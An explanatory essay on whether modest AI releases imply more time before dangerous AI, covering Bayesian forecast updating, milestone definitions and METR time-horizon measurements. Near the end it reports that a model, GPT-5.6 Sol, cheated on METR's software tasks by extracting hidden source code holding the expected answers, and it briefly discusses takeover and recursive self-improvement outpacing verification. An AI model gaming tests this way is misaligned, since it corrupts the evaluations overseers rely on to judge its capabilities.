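# Whether incremental AI progress means more time before dangerous AI arrives

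## The argument and the three steps it depends on

AI safety researchers study how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether the systems escape human control or people misuse them. Much of that work has to be done before AI is capable of such harm, and nobody knows when that will be. Every new model from a leading company is therefore evidence about the date. Many new models improve moderately on their predecessors, using known methods. After such a release, some observers conclude that dangerous AI is further away than they had feared, leaving more time for safety work. Others conclude from the same release that AI is still improving very fast.

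GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, drew both reactions. Peter Wildeford's newsletter essay *GPT-5* found incremental gains on formal tests, almost exactly in line with existing trends. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some people still moved their forecasts to later dates, but adds that a modest step does not mean progress has stalled. In the trade press, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports the hopeful view of Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, that the uneven abilities of AI systems are pushing many forecasts further into the future.

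Taken apart, the argument has three steps:

1. Progress was incremental, so dangerous AI will probably arrive later than people had expected.
2. A later arrival leaves more time, counted from today.
3. More time yields more safety.

### What counts as incremental progress

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which are large neural networks that learn from text and then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. For years the main way to improve them was scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The gains follow a scaling law, which in its simplest form is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the error that training tries to reduce, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of C multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b), so progress is predictable as long as companies can keep doubling C.

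Reinforcement learning is a later ingredient. The model attempts a problem many times, a check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training strengthens what the model did in the successful ones. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and global risks, said in a January 2026 podcast essay that companies push one ingredient until the returns shrink, then find another. They began with predicting text, went on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then turned to reinforcement learning for reasoning and to longer thinking time for each question. Overall progress can stay smooth while the ingredients change.

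Incremental progress means gains that come from known methods and stay on the existing trend. A new paradigm is a change of basic method as large as the move to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) or to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The border between the two is blurry. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, counted OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a breakthrough because it required a new training approach, but o1 was still a language model and a much smaller change than the transformer. Whether a model looks incremental also depends on what it is compared with. GPT-5 was a small step from the models just before it but a big advance over GPT-4, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* points out that this advance happened in stages.

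Two measures recur in the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score. The 50% time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

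On either measure, a model is incremental if it falls on the trend line through its predecessors, however steep that line is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, gives a doubling time of about seven months for the horizon between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a model that keeps to the trend has a horizon more than three times as long as that of a model one year older.

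### From the observation to more safety

In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote its median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. An update is a change in a probability caused by new evidence. The first step of the argument is that a forecaster who sees that a model is only an incremental improvement should update towards later dates.

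Whether that is right depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, draws the hopeful conclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) The post describes moderate improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini, calls progress slow and incremental, and sees no sign of a fast exponential trend that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research came to nearly the opposite view in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He looked at the time horizons of 2025, which were on trend or somewhat above it, and took them as evidence that fairly fast progress would continue, since AI could have levelled off soon after GPT-4 but had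 not. The two writers disagree partly about the facts, since one sees slow progress and the other fast, and partly about what to compare that progress with. Steady progress is a reason to expect AGI later than before if the forecaster had expected an imminent leap, but sooner if the forecaster had expected a plateau.

The second step subtracts today's date from the forecast date to get the time left, and this is easy to get wrong. The time left grows only if the forecast date moves later by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster puts the median for some milestone at the start of 2032, six years away. A year later, after a run of unexciting models, she moves it to the start of 2033. The milestone is still six years away. If she had left the forecast alone, it would be five years away.

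Revising a forecast does not delay dangerous AI. If the new forecast is right, the forecaster has only learned of an extra year that was already there. Knowing this is useful, since it may justify choosing a five-year project over a two-year one. But it can also mislead, because the median forecast may move later while the chance of arrival within the next two years hardly changes, and safety researchers have reason to plan for that chance too.

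The third step has respectable support, some of it from people who expect dangerous AI soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. The benefit of extra time is clearest for serial research, whose stages must follow one another, so that adding people cannot replace calendar time. Steven Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, puts much conceptual work in this category. He uses "endgame" for the last stretch before, or even after, people have AI powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. Some safety work has to wait for that stretch because it needs the actual system, but work that takes years of thinking, teaching or building tools has to start well before, and a later endgame leaves more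 time for it.

Kokotajlo, though, was arguing for a slowdown that governments and companies bring about on purpose. People who infer a delay from a disappointing model are not relying on any such effort, and the disappointment may reduce support for safety work. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this worry about a much harsher case, in which funding and interest collapse as they have before in AI research. The post reports that some people welcomed the prospect because it would give them more time to prepare, and asks whether anyone could use that time wisely if the field had lost credibility.

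### The counterargument from speed

Critics of the hopeful argument reply that the time people have to react depends on how fast capability grows, not on how novel the methods are. If AI systems go from harmless to dangerous in a few months, people have only those months to react, whether engineers achieved this by scaling an old architecture or by inventing a new one.

The time left before a milestone is d/v, where d is the distance still to cover and v is the speed of progress. The critics point to v, but the best case for more time is that d is large. *AI is Racing Forward* made that case by comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is fast but has a very wide ocean to cross. It listed tasks still out of reach, such as writing a tightly plotted novel and repairing an underperforming team, and expected that AI would need several more breakthroughs before it could lead its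 own improvement. Murray similarly says that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require systems with far more practical, real-world skill. We can learn little from the speed of progress on benchmarks about how much of the distance lies in skills they don't cover.

However, the ratio assumes a constant speed, and the more worrying form of the counterargument is that progress is accelerating. AI systems now help to build their successors, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between breakthroughs. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again, with people less and less involved. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that this matters for safety because each model arrives sooner than the last, so its makers have less time to verify it before it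 helps to build the next one.

There is some evidence that the process has begun. METR's best estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If v is rising, dividing the remaining distance by today's speed gives too late a date. Even if the speed has doubled, the width of the ocean remains uncertain.

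Part of the dispute also arises because "time" can mean two different intervals. Time left runs from today to a milestone, and warning time runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous capability to the point at which it can do serious harm. An incremental model might be a good reason to think that the first interval is long without giving any information about the second.

Takeoff, the third interval, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues compare two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before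 it first doubles within one. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be faster than anything in economic history.

Timelines can be long and takeoff fast, or timelines short and takeoff slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for preferring short timelines with a slow takeoff, because time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. If that is right, gaining a year before takeoff is not worth losing a year during it, and a later arrival date is good news only if it doesn't come with a shorter takeoff.

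### Which arrival

The argument assumes a milestone, and "when dangerous AI arrives" could refer to several. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published the most exact definitions for the middle of the list below. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the two milestones between them.

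| Milestone | What is true once AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Specific dangerous capability | AI can do serious harm in one field, such as cyberattacks or biology, while falling short of people in others |
| Automated coder | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather dismiss its human researchers than have the best human team without AI |
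| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could do all white-collar work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change the course of events |
| Visible harm | Damage or an AI takeover is plain to everyone |

The rows need not come in this order. Sarma and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities may precede AGI, however AGI is defined. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

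The same evidence can also move these dates by very different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, which nobody could have worked out from the first revision. Wording probably explains some of the gap between the two questions, since different phrasings of the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

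Forecast dates for different milestones can even move in opposite directions. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning made the models of 2025 much better at mathematics and code but did not give them a matching ability to book a flight or organise an event. A forecaster who saw this might well expect the automated coder sooner than before and TED-AI later. Similarly, a commenter in the online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, and TED-AI later.

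The split matters for the hopeful argument because the early milestones may bring about the later ones. An AI that can take over AI research could develop the general skills that AI still lacks, and Lifland and colleagues expect the interval between the two milestones to be short. In November 2026 they thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI would follow before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, AI's clumsiness at everyday tasks is weak evidence that dangerous AI is a long way off.

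Safety research can affect the outcome only while people can still act on its results, so it has to be done by the point of no return at the latest. That point may come before any visible harm. If a forecast puts visible harm a year later, researchers gain a year of useful work only if the point of no return also comes a year later.

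## How a year of steady progress should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows when a year of moderate gains should make early arrival look less likely. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AI progress is about to leap above its trend", and let E be the evidence, such as a year in which new models stayed on the trend. Then

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

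P(H) is the prior, the probability a forecaster gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(H|E) is the posterior, the probability she should give it afterwards. P(E|H) is how likely the evidence was if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is how likely it was overall, averaged across all the hypotheses she takes seriously. A hypothesis gains probability if the evidence was more likely under it than it was overall, and loses probability if the evidence was less likely. So to update on a steady year, she has to estimate how likely such a year was if a leap was coming, if the trend was going to continue, and if progress was running out.

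### Evidence the forecaster already expected

In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws out a consequence of the rule. Before the evidence comes in, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

If a forecaster expects next year's news to lower her probability on average, she should lower it now. She may think she will very likely see weak evidence for one side, but then she must also allow a small chance of strong evidence for the other.

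The same equation limits how much anyone can learn from an unsurprising year. Rearranged, it gives

P(H|E) − P(H) = P(not E) × [P(H|E) − P(H|not E)]

The bracket is at most 1, so no probability can change by more than P(not E). If a forecaster was 95% sure of an on-trend year, seeing one can change any of her probabilities, including those about arrival dates, by at most five percentage points.

A rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as long as the average expected change is zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise to 100%, but the 1% chance that it will fall to zero keeps the average at 99%. Lewis's *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) makes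 a similar point about a candidate with a 60% chance of winning. Good news might raise the figure to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, yet the forecaster will usually revise upwards. A run of small revisions in one direction, such as a forecast date for dangerous AI that gets a few months later every year, is therefore poor evidence of bad forecasting. Forecasters who update too slowly produce the same pattern, and Lewis thinks we can distinguish them from rational forecasters only by looking at track records across many questions.

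Carlsmith mainly worries about people who react to predictable evidence only once they see it. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable, and who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% today and jumps to 50% when the expected model appears, she has ignored something she already knew. People make the same mistake in reverse when an incremental model reassures them even though it is roughly what they expected.

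Steady progress can even be a reason to expect growing concern. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will pass a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death starts at 8%. It rises to 10% if they go a mile without seeing the sign. For AI, the reassuring sign might be an AI winter. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but not certain in the coming decades should expect to worry somewhat more as the years pass without an AI winter.

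### An invented example with three hypotheses

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks that progress in the coming years may jump above the trend, stay steady, or stall. She then sees a year of steady progress. Both arrival columns give the time from the start of that year.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of an on-trend year | Posterior | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival within 8 years |
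|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 25% | 20% | 10.5% | 70% | 90% |
| Steady | 50% | 70% | 73.7% | 15% | 60% |
| Stall | 25% | 30% | 15.8% | 2% | 10% |

The overall chance of an on-trend year was 0.25 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 47.5%. The posterior probability of a jump is therefore 5% divided by 47.5%, or 10.5%, and the other two posteriors are calculated the same way.

To get the chance of arrival by a given date, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its chance of arrival and adds the results. For arrival within four years, the total falls from 25.5% to 18.7%, which supports the hopeful argument for very early dates. For arrival within eight years, it barely changes, from 55.0% to 55.3%. The steady year made a jump less likely, which pushes the date later, but it also made a stall less likely, which pulls the date earlier. In the middle of the distribution, these two effects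 nearly cancel.

An on-trend year raises the probability of arrival by a given date if such a year was more likely in the cases where AI arrives by then than it was overall. The overall chance of an on-trend year was 47.5%. Among the cases with arrival within four years, it was only 34.9%, because most of them involve a jump. Among those with arrival within eight years, it was 47.7%, almost the same as the overall figure.

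The result depends heavily on the priors. The next table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| What the forecaster mainly expected | Priors: jump / steady / stall | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear favourite between jump and stall | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25.5% → 18.7% | 55.0% → 55.3% |
| A leap | 50 / 40 / 10 | 41.2% → 27.5% | 70.0% → 63.7% |
| Steady progress | 5 / 90 / 5 | 17.1% → 15.5% | 59.0% → 59.3% |
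| A plateau | 5 / 35 / 60 | 10.0% → 10.9% | 31.5% → 40.0% |

The forecaster who expected steady progress hardly moves her dates. The one who expected a leap moves hers later, as Greenblatt did in August 2025 after giving real weight to a leap that did not come. The one who expected a plateau moves hers earlier. Both revisions are correct, and they narrow the gap between the two forecasters' probabilities of arrival within eight years from 38.5 percentage points to 23.7.

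Whether an on-trend year raises or lowers a forecaster's probability of arrival depends on the date and on how likely she had thought a jump was. Suppose the prior for steady progress stays at 50% and she divides the other 50% between a jump and a stall. After an on-trend year, her probability of arrival within eight years rises if she had given a jump less than about 26%. For arrival within four years, the threshold is about 7%. The hopeful inference therefore holds across a wide range of priors for very early dates, but it holds for later dates only if she had thought a jump fairly likely.

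The forecast also depends on how likely an on-trend year is under each hypothesis, and people could reasonably dispute the 30% for a stall, since progress might look healthy until shortly before it stops. If a stall had a 60% chance of starting with an on-trend year, seeing one would raise the probability of a stall slightly, from 25% to 27%, instead of lowering it. The probability of arrival within eight years would then fall from 55% to 49%. Someone who expects a plateau can therefore defend the hopeful conclusion by arguing that plateaus give little warning, but on-trend years would then be weaker evidence about whether she is right.

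A year of data may also widen or narrow a forecast's distribution. The AI Futures Project told a reader that data from 2026 should, on average, make the date of the automated coder less uncertain, but that the uncertainty could easily grow if the date appeared to be moving later. In its model, computing power and the human research workforce grow more slowly further into the future, so a later forecast spreads over more years.

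### A later date is not always more time

In the first version of the example, the forecaster's median lies between the fourth and the eighth year. If the probability of arrival builds up evenly over those years, the median moves about five weeks later, from 7.3 to 7.4 years after the start. Because a year has passed, the median is now 6.4 years away, down from 7.3 at the start.

Her estimate of the chance of arrival within the next four years has risen, even though the chance of arrival by a fixed date has fallen. At the start, she gave a 25.5% chance of arrival within four years. A year later, the next four years run to the end of year five, and on the same assumption the chance is 27.9% (leaving aside the possibility that AI had already arrived in the first year).

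The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows the same difference in a real forecast. It reported only slightly shorter timelines, but because the forecast dates did not move later, the time left had shrunk by at least the months since the previous update.

Readers can also mistake a change of statistic for a delay. The mode of a forecast is its most likely date, and for AI arrival it often comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the group's old mode with a new prediction based on median settings.

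### What follows when AI has not arrived yet

A year without dangerous AI is evidence in itself, even for a forecaster who learns nothing else. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the general problem with the example of a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely. Someone opens the drawers one by one and does not find it. With n drawers, an initial probability L₀ that the letter is in the desk, and i drawers already searched, Bayes' rule gives

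chance that it is in the desk = (n − i)L₀ / (n − iL₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

The first of these falls as the search goes on, and the second rises.

| Drawers searched | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The same reasoning applies to years as to drawers. A forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, with each year equally likely. After four years without it, she should be less confident that it will arrive within the eight years, but more confident that it will arrive in the next year. Her median arrival date moves from the end of year five to the end of year seven, but because four years have passed, that date is three years away instead of five. After seven years without AI, she should think it probably won't arrive within the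 eight years, and her median moves beyond them.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus. Thirty-five saw that the long-run chance falls and 27 saw that the short-run chance rises, but only 12 saw both. None got all three numbers right on any version. A common mistake was to keep one of the two probabilities fixed, either the 80% chance that the letter was in the desk or the 10% chance for each drawer. Redrawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped many students, but in two follow-up surveys none of them then solved the bus problem. People may well make similar mistakes about AI, with some treating every missed date as a reason to relax and others never lowering their long-run estimate.

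The rise in the short-run chance depends on assuming that every drawer is equally likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that dangerous AI arrives in the coming year and a 10% chance that it arrives the year after. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, she should raise her estimate for the second to about 17%, which is still well below 40%.

The usual way to describe such differences is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next short period given that it has not happened yet. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through constant, rising and falling hazards. If the hazard is constant at 10% a year, the median is always about 6.6 years away, so each year without AI moves the forecast date a year later. The time left shrinks if the hazard is rising and grows if it is falling, as in Lindy's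 law.

A large part of the fall that looks like good news would occur even with a constant hazard. In the invented example, the chance of arrival within four years of the start fell from 25.5% to 18.7%. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard and learned only that AI had not arrived in the first year would have lowered the estimate from 25.5% to 19.8%, because three years remained instead of four.

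*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI would arrive 15 to 25 years in the future. If people give the same answer every year, the predicted date moves back by a year each time. That would be reasonable if the chance of AI arriving within the next year stayed the same, and nothing seen during the year suggested that AI had come closer.

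But a year of on-trend progress differs from an empty drawer because it shows how much AI systems have improved, not only that dangerous AI hasn't arrived. The Forum post has a closer parallel in a forecasting question about whether India would have at least 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023. Outside experts had estimated 160 in 2021. India had to pass through every number in between to reach 200, so the chance of crossing the line in any given month would plausibly rise as the total grew. If dangerous AI lies further along the existing trend, each on-trend year likewise brings it closer and raises the hazard. If it needs some ability that the trend does not measure, the desk may be the better comparison.

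The more probability a forecaster gave to dangerous AI arriving in years that have since passed without it, the more she should change her forecast. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, led to a dispute about this. One commenter objected that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so 2028 would be too early to test their predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2034. If 2028 ends without dangerous AI and she learns nothing else, her probability of arrival by the end of 2034 should fall to (50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5%, which is a reason to adjust her forecast but not to abandon it.

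A forecast that names an early date is easier to test. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. If those months pass without such a system, anyone who put most of their probability on them will have to revise their forecast heavily, while someone whose forecast centres on 2035 will barely have to change it.

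### How much one release can show

Most people see AI progress as a series of product releases, but a release is a weaker signal than a year of measurements. Suppose capability doubles every seven months. If a company releases a model every three and a half months, each will be about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If another company waits fourteen months between releases, each model will be four times as capable. The first company's progress will look more incremental, although both are improving at the same rate. A name such as "GPT-5" adds to the confusion, because people expect as large a step as between earlier whole-number versions.

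The date the public learns of a model also matters. Wildeford's *GPT-5* describes OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration of o3 as shocking, with benchmark results well beyond what people had expected. When the model came out, later than hoped, it seemed underwhelming against the expectations the demonstration had raised. A forecaster who counted the demonstration as a leap and the release as a disappointment would have drawn opposite lessons from the same model.

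A company's decision about which model to release can depend on cost as much as capability. A reader of Greenblatt's post on the Redwood Research blog asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model that could, undercut Anthropic's prices, or avoid alarming the public while it built better systems. These motives would not show that OpenAI had better systems, but they would make a modest release more likely even if it did.

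In the invented example, suppose a company on the verge of a jump would still release an unremarkable model half the time, and would do so 70% of the time under either steady progress or a stall. After such a release, the chance of arrival within four years falls only from 25.5% to 22.1%, whereas a full on-trend year would lower it to 18.7%. The chance of arrival within eight years falls slightly, from 55% to 52%, because an unremarkable release doesn't help distinguish steady progress from a stall.

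Greenblatt replied that most of his revision came from what he had learned over the year, not from GPT-5. He had used the release as an occasion to write it up. A year's evidence covers several companies and many models, so one company's decisions about price and timing affect it much less than they affect a single release.

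## From a rate of growth to an arrival date

A year of measurements gives a forecaster a rate of growth, and with a rate and a threshold she can calculate a date. On METR's measure, steady progress is exponential, because the time horizon takes the same time to double whether it is long or short. If the horizon is h today and the doubling time is T, then after a time t it will be h × 2^(t/T). Solving for the moment when it reaches a threshold H gives

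time to threshold = T × log₂(H / h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and T is how long each one takes.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. If the threshold is one working month, about 167 hours, the horizon would have to become 46.8 times as long, which takes 5.55 doublings. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 207 days. On the newer tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days if the trend line starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

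| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from GPT-5 to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 3.1 years | September 2028 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years | August 2027 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 1.35 years | December 2026 |

Every row uses the same model and threshold, yet the dates are up to 21 months apart. A single release changes the date much less. If a new model's horizon is 25% longer than expected, the date moves earlier by about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at the middle rate.

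A single release also can't easily show which rate is right. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 six months after GPT-5, and by then the three rates implied horizons of about 7, 9 and 15 hours. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which covers all three.

### How METR measures the horizon

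The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times people with the relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. How long a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. METR suggests this is because AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one.

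The choice of a 50% success threshold makes a large difference. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that when METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had doubled, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. If the worked example requires 80% reliability and so starts from 25 minutes, it takes 8.65 doublings, or 3.1 years at the middle rate instead of 2.0.

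The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar for this reason. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

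| Model | Release | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable value |

METR has revised these figures as its methods changed. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes in the first measurement to 214 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1, although the model was the same. At the middle rate, that change makes the arrival date in the worked example 12 weeks earlier. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20% and would make the date up to six weeks later.

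The bigger problem is that METR has too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Above that length, a few successes or failures can change the estimate greatly.

Cheating can also make the horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) lists three estimates of the model's horizon, none of which METR considered robust. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if METR discards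 those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The lowest and highest of the three estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months at the middle rate.

METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the update and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

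### Why exponential growth can look slow

If the horizon starts at 30 seconds, the first five doublings add about 15 minutes and the next five add more than eight hours. All ten doublings are the same size on a logarithmic chart, but someone tracking the horizon in minutes would see very little change for years.

Benchmark scores can hide growth in a different way. Suppose a benchmark consists only of tasks that take people 16 hours and, for simplicity, that β is 1 in METR's curve.

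| 50% horizon | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h | 64 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 16-hour tasks | 1.5% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The first doubling of the horizon adds 1.5 percentage points to the benchmark score, and the doubling from 8 to 16 hours adds 17. The gains shrink again near the top because the score cannot pass 100%. A forecaster who follows one benchmark could see the score barely move, then jump, then barely move again, while the horizon grows steadily.

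The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining easy and hard benchmarks. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, at 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Wiblin describes a larger acceleration, to two or three times the earlier pace, beginning with the first reasoning models in September 2024. He says that other ways of dividing up the data show a smaller acceleration.

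A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR had tested, a five-point difference in the index went with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would therefore double every four months, the same as Wiblin's figure for METR's recent trend. This agreement is only a weak check, since the conversion itself comes from METR's data.

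Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the index to infer that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Projecting from GPT-5 to mid-November 2026 with the three doubling times in the worked example gives 17, 42 and 135 hours. If Todd's estimate refers to 50% success, it fits the middle rate best.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these curves shows the growth of capability itself. To call progress exponential, or a particular model a small step, we would need a scale on which every unit meant the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Neither benchmark scores nor task lengths provide such a scale.

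The choice of scale greatly affects a forecast. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew by about seven minutes a month on average. Extending that as a straight line in minutes puts a one-month horizon more than a century away. The same line also gives a horizon of 4.3 hours for February 2026, which is below the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, so the exponential fits this measure much better. But we cannot tell from METR's data whether AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of one month, one year or ten years.

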